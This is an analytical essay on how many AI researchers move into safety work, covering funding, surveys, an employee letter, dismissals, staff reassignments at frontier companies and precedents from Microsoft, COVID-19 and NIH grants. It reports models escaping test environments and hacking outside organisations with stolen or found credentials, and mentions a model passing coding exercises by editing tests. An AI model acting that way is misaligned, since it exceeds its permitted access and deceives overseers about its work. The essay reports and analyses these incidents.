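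Outside the companies, much of the work depends on grants. Foundations spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, probably more than half of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where this money goes. They leave promising proposals unfunded because they don't have time to examine them, so more donations alone would not fix the problem. A researcher whose project doesn't suit the largest funder also has few others to ask. Advertised public-sector jobs are concentrated too, with the UK's AI Security Institute accounting for 215 of the 386 advertisements Zurek found.

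### What researchers say about safety

Good pay and an open position would not attract researchers who thought safety work was pointless. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences how much priority society should give AI safety research, compared with what it gets now. About half of the 352 respondents in 2016 wanted it to have more priority (21% response rate), as did 69% of 738 in 2022 (17%) and 70% of 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

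More than four in five of the researchers did not reply to the later surveys, and those with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety to have higher priority, but only 1.5% of papers at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied were about it. Even if every researcher who did not reply disagreed, about 10% of those asked would still have wanted safety to have higher priority.

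Concern about AI risk may have been necessary for researchers to take up safety work, but the timing also suggests that it had little effect until the work became easy to start. Most of the recorded change in opinion had happened by 2022, when safety papers were still below 1% of the total. The rapid growth came afterwards, once researchers had large language models to experiment on and could do safety research with the skills they already had.

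A researcher can, without hypocrisy, believe that society should spend more on safety and still think that other people are better suited to the job. The surveys covered researchers' views on society's priorities, not their own plans. To find out how well concern predicts a move, someone would have to ask researchers about both and then check what the same people were doing a few years later. Persuasion also has limits, since several prominent AI researchers have spent many hours on the arguments for catastrophic risk and remain unconvinced.

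### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the danger that AI systems will soon automate AI research. It had 1,171 signatories in late July and later reached 1,386. The signatories wrote that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or pledge to change jobs.

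The signatories greatly outnumber the safety researchers at these companies. McAleese found 90 technical safety staff at four of them in 2025. Even if the true number was three times that and all of them signed, about 900 of the July signatories were doing other work. Some of the best-known signatories run capability research, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed.

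This is good evidence that worry about AI is common among people who build it and that they will say so under their own names, but it is weaker evidence of how common the worry is. Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ at least 8,000 people, so the July signatories were at most about 15% of staff at the companies concerned, and a far smaller share once Google and Meta are included. Many others may have agreed without signing. Signing was also fairly safe for anyone whose chief executive had signed.

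The letter is poor evidence that people are about to move into safety work, and its main argument gives them a reason to stay put. The signatories believe that no company can realistically slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor will stop unilaterally. A capability researcher who accepts this may expect her employer to replace her within weeks if she leaves. On that view, it makes sense to press for rules that bind every company and keep working in the meantime. She could still do some good by moving to a safety team, since that doesn't depend on slowing anyone down, but the letter is about a different remedy.

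### Resignations

A few people have gone further than signing. When Coxon resigned, he publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, and Curi reported that several colleagues endorsed his concerns while continuing to work there. In early October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches. He complained that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also argued that alignment needs new science before companies build much more capable systems.

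Whether such departures raise or lower the safety share depends on what people do next. Jan Leike resigned as a head of alignment at OpenAI in 2024, criticised the company's priorities, and went to do the same kind of work at Anthropic, so the field did not lose him. Coxon and Robinson both turned first to public argument, Robinson with an essay and a long podcast interview. This may change policy, and it might count as governance work, but it is not research. If Robinson stays out of technical and policy jobs, the broad count of safety workers falls by one. If a capability researcher quits in protest and leaves AI, the safety share rises very slightly, although nobody has done any more safety work.

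A dozen resignations would be only about 1% of the July signatories. They matter more for what potential applicants learn from them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the attack.

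They say OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs (The Indian Express, 2026). Korbak says a manager told him he had lost his post because of how he communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

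OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but gave no details, saying it keeps employment matters private. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

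Both sides agree that the dispute involves information, and Korbak and Balesni say it concerned what they told outsiders. An employee whose job is to help an outside investigator has to share some things the company would prefer to keep private, and the employee and the company could easily disagree in good faith about where to stop. A real leak or a pretext is also plausible. An outsider can't tell which happened without the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

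A researcher has to decide whether to join a safety team at OpenAI without knowing either. If she believes the three, she could lose her job for doing it well. If she believes the company, she still has to work out which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed, and she can't learn that from the public statements. She could avoid the problem by doing safety work at another company or a non-profit. A capability researcher already at OpenAI can avoid it more easily by staying on her current team.

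## How companies move their own staff to safety work

A frontier company can make a capability researcher a safety researcher by reassigning her. She already has a salary, a computing budget and access to unreleased models, and her managers know how good she is. An outside applicant may spend months on a fellowship to gain the company's trust.

Hiring takes longer than transferring staff, even when it goes well. Jeffrey Ladish says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen by February 2024. Ladish left the company in 2022, so the growth probably took more than a year. In November 2026, Anthropic announced the transfer of more than 100 people at once.

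Reassigning staff also changes the balance between safety and capability work more than hiring the same number of safety researchers does. Suppose a company has 200 people on safety work and 800 on capability work. If it moves 100 people from capability to safety, it has 300 and 700. To reach the same ratio by hiring, it would need 143 new safety researchers, because the capability side would still have 800 people. This advantage lasts only while the vacated posts stay empty. If the company hires 100 replacements, it ends up with 300 and 800, just as if it had hired 100 safety researchers.

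Staff whom a company moves to safety work may also be less suited to it than people who chose it. An engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips can probably learn to secure a computing cluster fairly quickly. But she may never have needed to judge whether an experiment shows that a model deceived its developers, which takes a different skill. The company can also move her back just as easily.

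### The incidents of summer 2026

The moves followed a series of incidents in which models under test attacked real organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* gives the dates. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. On 30 July, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model reach the internet. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests, according to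 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Anthropic's two rounds of moves

Anthropic's first large move, in August, mostly involved product engineers. It sent about 150 of them to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and pre-training researchers took on safeguard and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria, which suggests that Anthropic intended the move to be temporary.

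Only part of this was safety work, even in the broad sense. Reliability engineers keep a service running, which any software company needs, and privacy counts as safety work only under the widest definitions. If the 150 people were split evenly between the three teams, 50 went to security.

The second round came from the teams that make the models more capable. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that dozens of technical staff had already left reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. He also announced the move of more than 100 people. These were in addition to the dozens, according to Mathur, Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until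 January* (2026).

The second group includes several of Anthropic's most senior capability team leads, according to EconoTimes. Safety groups are short of supervisors, so these leads may contribute more than one would expect from so few people, though they would still have to learn which safety problems are worth working on.

The two rounds can't be added together to show that Anthropic has moved 300 people to safety work, because some of the pre-training researchers who took on safeguard tasks in August may be among the dozens in Amodei's essay. The moves also differ in length. Rojas reports that the dozens moved indefinitely, while the product engineers had exit criteria. It is unclear how long the latest hundred will stay.

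The amount of work that reassigned staff contribute depends heavily on how long they stay. If 150 engineers spend two months on security, they contribute 25 person-years. A hundred researchers contribute 100 person-years if they stay for a year, but fewer than 12 if they go back after six weeks.

### What the new posts involve

Amodei's four kinds of work fall on both sides of the line between narrow and broad safety work.

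| Kind of work | Examples at Anthropic | Sense of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Building training environments and data sets that make Claude honest and harmless; testing whether it stays that way | Narrow |
| Monitoring | Watching in real time what models do during training and testing | Narrow |
| Safeguards | Improving the classifiers that detect misuse | Broad |
| Security | Building restricted computing clusters; fixing flaws in internal software | Broad |

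The first row is based on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which describes a team that also designs Claude's persona. On security, Mathur reported that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write.

Press accounts of the essay don't break the hundred down by kind of work. If "dozens" means 40, then 140 people moved in the second round, or about 6% of the technical staff, assuming as before that half of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees are technical. Anthropic also had safety staff before the moves. McAleese counted 40 in technical safety research in 2025, and Ladish said in early 2024 that the security team of a few dozen would soon double, which would make it about 70.

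Together these groups total 250 people, or 10% of technical staff. The earlier estimate of 200 left out most of the existing security team. Under the broad definition of safety work, Anthropic may already have reached the lowest of the three thresholds for a large share.

The narrow share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 7.2%, depending on how many of the 140 went to alignment and monitoring rather than security and safeguards. The narrow count would be 40 people if none did and 180 if all did. Both older counts are out of date, and Anthropic has surely hired more safety staff since, so the true figures are probably higher. But if 70% of employees are technical, the broad share falls from 10% to about 7%.

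### The six-week delay

Amodei also postponed the pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

The delay makes the staff moves easier. Pre-training a frontier model is expensive, and few managers would take experienced people off a run in progress. With no run until January, they can work on security or alignment with less disruption to the company. But the pressure to move them back will be greatest when training starts. Where they are working a few months into the run will be good evidence of whether Anthropic has changed its priorities.

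Amodei argued that only a few months usually separate one American AI company from another, and that their lead over Chinese competitors seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay. Anthropic will lose less than the full six weeks because it has continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. For example, a researcher can test a new training method on a small model in December and have it ready for the large one in January.

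Anthropic held back finished models too. It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it limited internal use of one model while it did more testing. Scripps News reported that Amodei called these delays costly. The company still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so customers had new models to buy while it held back the next generation.

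### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI has disclosed more about changes to its model training than about moving staff to safety work. In August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller models.

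Monitoring takes a good deal of computing power because a second model has to read what the first one does. OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference it covered, according to *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026). If it covered half of all internal inference, total internal inference would rise by about 10%. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use in which the model had access to tools (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

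Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of the company's computing power had moved to safety work. This is a large transfer for a company whose main expense is computing power. It is unclear how many people moved with it, and the figure is a poor guide because a handful of engineers can run a monitoring system that uses thousands of chips, while a dozen theorists may need almost none. If most of the shift went to monitoring, OpenAI could have become considerably more careful without much change in the share of its researchers who work on safety.

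Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not publicly known to have moved staff on Anthropic's scale, although Google and Meta had incidents of their own. Moving even a small number of people would make a difference. McAleese found five technical safety staff at Meta in 2025, so moving 100 of the company's engineers to safety work would multiply that number by 21.

### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

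Companies can also break up safety teams, and OpenAI has done so more than once. In July 2023 it founded a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

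The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power tripled in a year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. Chen's 5% to 10% is a share of a far larger total, so it may well be more computing power than OpenAI promised Superalignment.

In February 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team. Much of the team's job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, so it is doubtful whether its work counted as safety research. Its former head, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI and signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, as did Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In July, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research. Accounts conflict about what has happened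 to its preparedness team, which assesses whether models have dangerous capabilities, so it would be premature to count that team as a loss.

### Does merging a team spread its work?

Defenders of such mergers reply that safety work belongs in every team and that a separate department lets everyone else ignore it. Whether they are right depends on how people spend their time after the merger.

A research organisation of 600 people might have 30 who work full time on safety, then dissolve their team and ask everyone to share its work. If all 600 people spend 5% of their time on safety, the total is still the equivalent of 30 full-time staff. If they spend 10%, the total doubles to 60. But if the other 570 carry on as before and product deadlines take up half the time of the former safety staff, the total falls to 15. A count of people whose main aim is safety might show zero in all three cases.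 Both the closure of a safety team and a company's assurance that everyone now does safety work are therefore weak evidence about whether that work has declined.

Some safety work seems to go better inside the training teams. If a model can pass a coding exercise by editing the test instead of fixing the program, training on that exercise teaches it to cheat. The engineer who wrote the exercise is best placed to repair it, and a separate safety team might find the problem only after training had finished. Anthropic's recent changes include work of this kind. It is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make models better aligned, Mathur reported, and before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make a model harder to monitor.

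OpenAI's new rules also add safety tasks to ordinary research. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before it is released to the public. The company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which it acknowledges slows down releases. Researchers who want to ship a model now have to help produce that evidence. Because OpenAI is accepting slower releases, the rules support the integration argument better than a statement of principle would.

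It doesn't show that the merger led to the stricter safeguards, though. OpenAI dates them from the Hugging Face incident, which happened in the same month. A company with a large separate safety department might have introduced the same reviews after such an embarrassment, and perhaps earlier.

Superalignment is the better test for research that isn't tied to a product. The team studied how to control systems that did not yet exist, so no launch depended on its results. Such work is easy to postpone whenever a training team needs more people or chips. The team's leader complained of a shortage of computing power even while the team had its own name and a public promise, and his researchers probably had no stronger claim once they belonged to other groups.

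A safety researcher inside a training team may also find it harder to object to a launch, since she often has to convince her own manager. A check from outside the team can help. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security, but it says only that they "may" review or oversee decisions, which doesn't guarantee that they will see every one.

Integration therefore seems reasonable for monitoring, testing and repairing training data, but it seems to protect long-term research poorly. A merged organisation could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many full-time-equivalent staff and how much computing power it devoted to safety before and after the change.

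### Competition between companies

How many staff a company will move to safety work on its own depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Until February 2026, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed it to stop building more capable models if it could not keep them safe, as Sarah Myers West explained in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. The third version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop alone. Later that year, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

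A company may do more for safety by staying ahead of its rivals, because its safety researchers can study the most capable models before anyone else, and governments and rivals are more likely to copy a leading company. But a company that accepts this argument has a reason to limit how many researchers it reassigns to safety. If moving 100 capability researchers makes the company safer and moving 1,000 makes it fall behind, it will stop somewhere in between, however serious the danger.

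In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company can set an example from second place or a tie for first. He also thinks that Anthropic draws other companies into a faster race while trying to raise their standards, and that its own standards are still far too low to justify this. Amodei has answered critics by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

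Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He claims that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. This is plausible where employers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom are worried about AI. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of what recruits want.

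The events of August fit both accounts. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down first, while Anthropic maintained that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Within about two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication, as Fortune (2026) reported. They may be partly right, but both companies had also just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations, which would have been reason enough to slow down.

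Investors could also constrain these moves, but there is little sign of that so far. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Heath found it hard to imagine that a listed company could do the same without a strong market reaction. Anthropic slowed down in November, 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, especially for a new share in a volatile market, but it suggests that investors were not alarmed by a six-week delay. They might react differently to a year-long delay or the transfer of half the pre-training staff.

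### Antitrust law

If each company fears falling behind, they could all agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic is free to delay its own training run or move its engineers to safety work. If it agreed with OpenAI that both would do so, a court might see two competitors restricting what they produce.

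A concern for safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on AI would concern the timing of research rather than prices, and its defenders could argue that it left companies free to compete in other ways, but few general counsels would want to be the first to test this.

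Companies can cooperate on research with less legal risk. If Google DeepMind shares a better way of monitoring models with Meta, both can do more than before, and neither has promised to delay a release. A promise by both to keep 20% of their researchers on safety work would be harder to defend legally, since it would limit how many researchers each could put on capability work. This leaves companies to announce their own measures and hope that others follow.

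Companies can also ask for a law. American antitrust rules generally allow competitors to petition the government together, even for legislation that would restrict competition among them. In its August post, Anthropic called for coordinated pacing through a "lawful" mechanism, Axios reported. An essay published by OpenAI promises that the company will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but its author believes broader interventions are required.

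Amodei wants legislation to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would make safety researchers more valuable to a company, even though it wouldn't dictate how many to employ. Moving an engineer from pre-training to alignment now usually delays the next model. If the company could not legally train that model without better alignment, moving her might be the quickest way to get it built.

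## How fast researchers changed subject in other fields

In January 2002, Bill Gates sent everyone at Microsoft a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". The next month, the company stopped writing new Windows code so that its programmers could look for security flaws. This is the closest precedent for Anthropic's decision to move engineers to security and alignment. Scientists have also changed subject in large numbers without an order from an employer, most visibly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

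### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft ordered 8,500 engineers to stop development and instead review the Windows source code, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. Microsoft planned to spend a month on the review, but it took nearly two. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) linked the halt to the memo and to recently discovered vulnerabilities. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's software the year before.

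The engineers first had to learn what to look for, in classes on working out how an attacker might get in, reviewing code and staging test attacks. According to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*, they filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days. That is 9,500 seats, enough for everyone who had stopped coding.

InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reported that every Windows engineer received the training, along with several thousand engineers from other parts of the company, and that the whole effort cost more than $100 million. Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 person-years. Microsoft could easily afford it, since it had just reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion.

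The obvious reason the share was so high is that the engineers' employer ordered them to switch. Nobody had to apply for a post or take a pay cut. But the order was temporary, and most of the engineers went back to building Windows.

Microsoft kept a set of security procedures and a permanent security staff that made up a smaller share of the company. It began issuing security fixes on a fixed monthly date in 2003 and introduced a new process for writing secure software in 2004. Twenty years after the memo, it had more than 8,500 security experts, according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). That is about the number of engineers who stopped work in 2002, but the company had roughly 200,000 employees by 2022, so the experts were about 4% of its staff.

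Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) also claimed that every group in the company had taken up security, privacy and reliability. Outside evidence on the early results is mixed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly one year later trustworthy computing a work in progress* (2003) reported that Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, compared with 60 in 2001 and 100 in 2000. A company that searches harder for flaws will find more of them, so the increase from 2001 may be a good sign. One observer called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for Windows security. Ten days after the article appeared, the Slammer worm spread around the world through Microsoft's database software.

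### COVID-19

Scientists took up COVID-19 research in very large numbers, mostly by choice. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for work on the disease from January 2020 to the start of August 2021 (*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, 2021). They found 720,801 authors, more than 7% of everyone who had published anything in that time. The share was 9.3% among authors with at least five full papers in their careers, and 18.7% among authors in the top 2% of their subfield by citations.

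Researchers whose fields were closer to COVID-19 were more likely to publish on it. Among authors with at least five papers, 37% in emergency and critical care medicine had done so, compared with 32% in virology, 18% across clinical medicine and 1.7% in physics and astronomy. Some researchers published far outside their own field, including an expert on solar cells who wrote about how the disease spread among health workers.

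Clinical medicine is probably a better comparison for AI safety than science as a whole, because capability researchers already understand the systems that safety researchers study, much as hospital doctors already understood infections. If AI researchers responded as clinicians did, nearly a fifth would publish something on safety within 19 months. That share is well above the lowest threshold of 10% and close to the second threshold.

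Many of the researchers who published on COVID-19 may have worked on it only briefly, though. About 7% of authors published on it, but it accounted for only 3.7% of papers, and many of those were letters, notes or editorials. Only 9,809 of the 720,801 authors (1.4%) had ten or more publications on it in 19 months, which suggests that it had become a main subject for them. The recent growth in AI safety papers is weak evidence of researchers changing subject for the same reason, since many of the authors may do most of their work on something else.

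Ioannidis and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers they counted had given up their earlier work or taken up the new subject alongside it. Their count ends in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, so it can't show how many people stayed with the new subject.

COVID-19 looks like an exception next to five other infectious diseases covered by the same kind of search. It drew 245,222 established authors in 2020. HIV/AIDS, which has killed more than 35 million people, never attracted more than 17,968 new authors in a year, and it reached that figure in 2016, some 35 years after doctors first described AIDS. H1N1 influenza caused a pandemic in 2009, but only 13,983 established authors published on it in its busiest year, 2011. The peaks for Zika and Ebola were 10,182 and 6,855.

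Daily news coverage of an emergency is therefore not enough to make a large share of scientists change subject. COVID-19 lockdowns also closed laboratories and interrupted other research, so many scientists gave up little by writing about the disease. Governments and other funders committed $14 billion directly to research on it. Because the pandemic disrupted nearly everything, a surgeon or an economist could write about its effect on surgery or the economy without changing fields.

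### AI's turn to neural networks

AI researchers have changed direction quickly before. Only a minority of computer vision researchers worked on neural networks before 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. Two years later, nearly all the entrants used them, and the approach, now called deep learning, spread to speech, translation and game playing. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers who had treated translation, summarisation and question answering as separate problems began to study large language models, which can do all three.

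No emergency caused either change. A researcher could see on a benchmark that the new method beat hers, and if she kept using hers she would probably lose contests and have papers rejected. She already had most of the mathematics and programming she needed. Companies soon paid well for the new skills, which helped make the changes permanent.

But these researchers changed their methods much more than their aims. Someone who labelled photographs with hand-designed features in 2011 was usually still labelling photographs in 2014. A capability researcher who moves to safety mostly keeps her tools but changes her purpose. She also gets no such obvious signal to move, because a better way of detecting deception in a model rarely wins a contest that capability researchers already enter. ImageNet shows that people in this field can retrain within two years, but it is much weaker evidence that they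 will adopt a new goal.

### US biodefence research after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, and five people died. In response, Congress raised the biodefence research budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion within about two years.

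Laboratories moved into the research that had funding. Many applicants were already microbiologists and could use familiar methods on a different bacterium. By 2005, enough research had shifted that more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the NIH was favouring rare organisms that might serve as weapons over those that cause far more disease.

The biodefence budget is a poor guide to how many researchers changed subject, because a laboratory could win a biodefence grant and carry on with its other projects. Funding also stayed high for years, so we can't learn from this case what researchers do when the money stops.

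### What it costs to redirect a scientist

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied that question using other NIH grants. The agency usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours, and invites applications. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

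He then estimated how much money it takes to make scientists apply for work outside their usual subject. Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science*, treats each scientist as weighing what she might gain from entering a competition against what it would cost her. In simplified form, her expected payoff is

V = W(s, p, n) − C(s)

where s is the similarity between the topic and her earlier papers, p is the money on offer, n is the number of rivals she expects, W is the expected gain and C is the cost of entering. She applies if V is above zero. Some competitions offer more money than others, and any given competition is close to the work of some scientists and far from that of others. By observing who applied to which, Myers could work out how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

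An algorithm scores the similarity of two documents by the topics they share, giving more weight to rare topics. For example, two papers that both discuss a particular monkey virus score higher than two that both discuss cells.

Scientists valued one standard deviation of similarity to their current work as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. One standard deviation is a small change of subject. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her nearest next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and a typical one might be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Getting her to choose the DNA vaccine project instead of the dengue trial would take about four times the money. An early version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.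 Scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in what they study.

Scientists' decisions to apply also depended far more on how similar their work was to the topic than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder who announces a new topic therefore gets applications mostly from people who already work near it.

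For safety to rise from 2% to 10% of a field of 10,000, 800 researchers would have to switch, which would cost $3.2 billion at $4 million each. Foundations now spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, so this would use up several years of their grants. The cost is probably lower in AI, because a programmer can use the same chips to study deception and coding ability, whereas a piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for another project. But the cost could be higher for the best-paid people, because Myers measured research funding, which scientists can't spend on themselves.

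Targeted grants may more than pay for themselves despite their high cost, because more productive scientists pursue them, according to the published abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020). Myers also notes that hardly any major funder pays scientists simply to change subject. AI safety fellowships partly fill this gap, though most places go to junior researchers.

### Antibiotics

Decades of alarm about antibiotic resistance have not drawn researchers into developing new antibiotics. Resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year, and governments have repeatedly warned about the problem and paid for some of the early research. Yet most large drug companies have closed or sold their antibiotic programmes.

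The main reason is that a good new antibiotic sells badly. Doctors hold it in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and patients who get it usually take it for only a week or two. Achaogen, a Californian company, won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A chemist who left such a company could use her skills on cancer drugs, which sell for far more and may be taken for months.

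Antibiotic research needs an unusual buyer who will pay for a drug and then keep it in reserve. Some safety research is similarly hard to sell. A company can sell a model that gives fewer harmful answers, but it earns nothing directly from a theory of how a system far more capable than today's might deceive its developers. Transferable skills can also make it as easy for researchers to leave a field as to enter it, since a safety researcher who is good at training models can get a capability job too.

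### The penalty for moving

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and co-authors, 2025) examined what happens to researchers' work when they change subject, using millions of scientific articles from 1970 to 2020 and US patents from 1985 to 2020.

To measure how far a scientist has moved, they compare the journals her new paper cites with the journals her earlier papers cited. Count the citations to each journal in her earlier work and call the list of counts a. Do the same for the new paper and call the list b. The distance is

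pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A paper with the same mix of journals as before scores 0, and one with no journals in common scores 1.

For example, a researcher's earlier papers might cite machine learning venues 30 times and language processing venues 40 times, while her new paper cites language processing 30 times and computer security 40 times. Only language processing appears in both, so the dot product is 40 × 30 = 1,200. Each set of counts, treated as a vector, has length 50, so her pivot is 1 − 1,200/2,500 = 0.52, about half the maximum.

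Impact declines as researchers move further from their earlier work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the study, praises its data and wide scope but raises several doubts. Rewards for work in a new area may arrive later, so early citations may understate its value. Journals' preferences may have changed, and journals may be a poor stand-in for fields. Researchers may also be more likely to move when their old work is going badly, so some who moved might have had less impact even if they had stayed.

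A capability researcher who begins to study alignment training will cite many of the same conferences as before, so a pivot score based on journals could be close to 0 even though the purpose of her work has changed completely. If the penalty for moving comes from unfamiliar knowledge, that score is about right and her penalty should be small. A move to AI governance, or to the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, would score much higher and probably bring a much larger penalty.

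The penalty for changing subject starts early in a career, before people have any reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. The disadvantage was about three quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who published in the new discipline, though the evidence is only suggestive. Students who switched disciplines were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Safety employers also put great trust in recommendations from colleagues they know, so a few well-connected supervisors could help many newcomers get hired.

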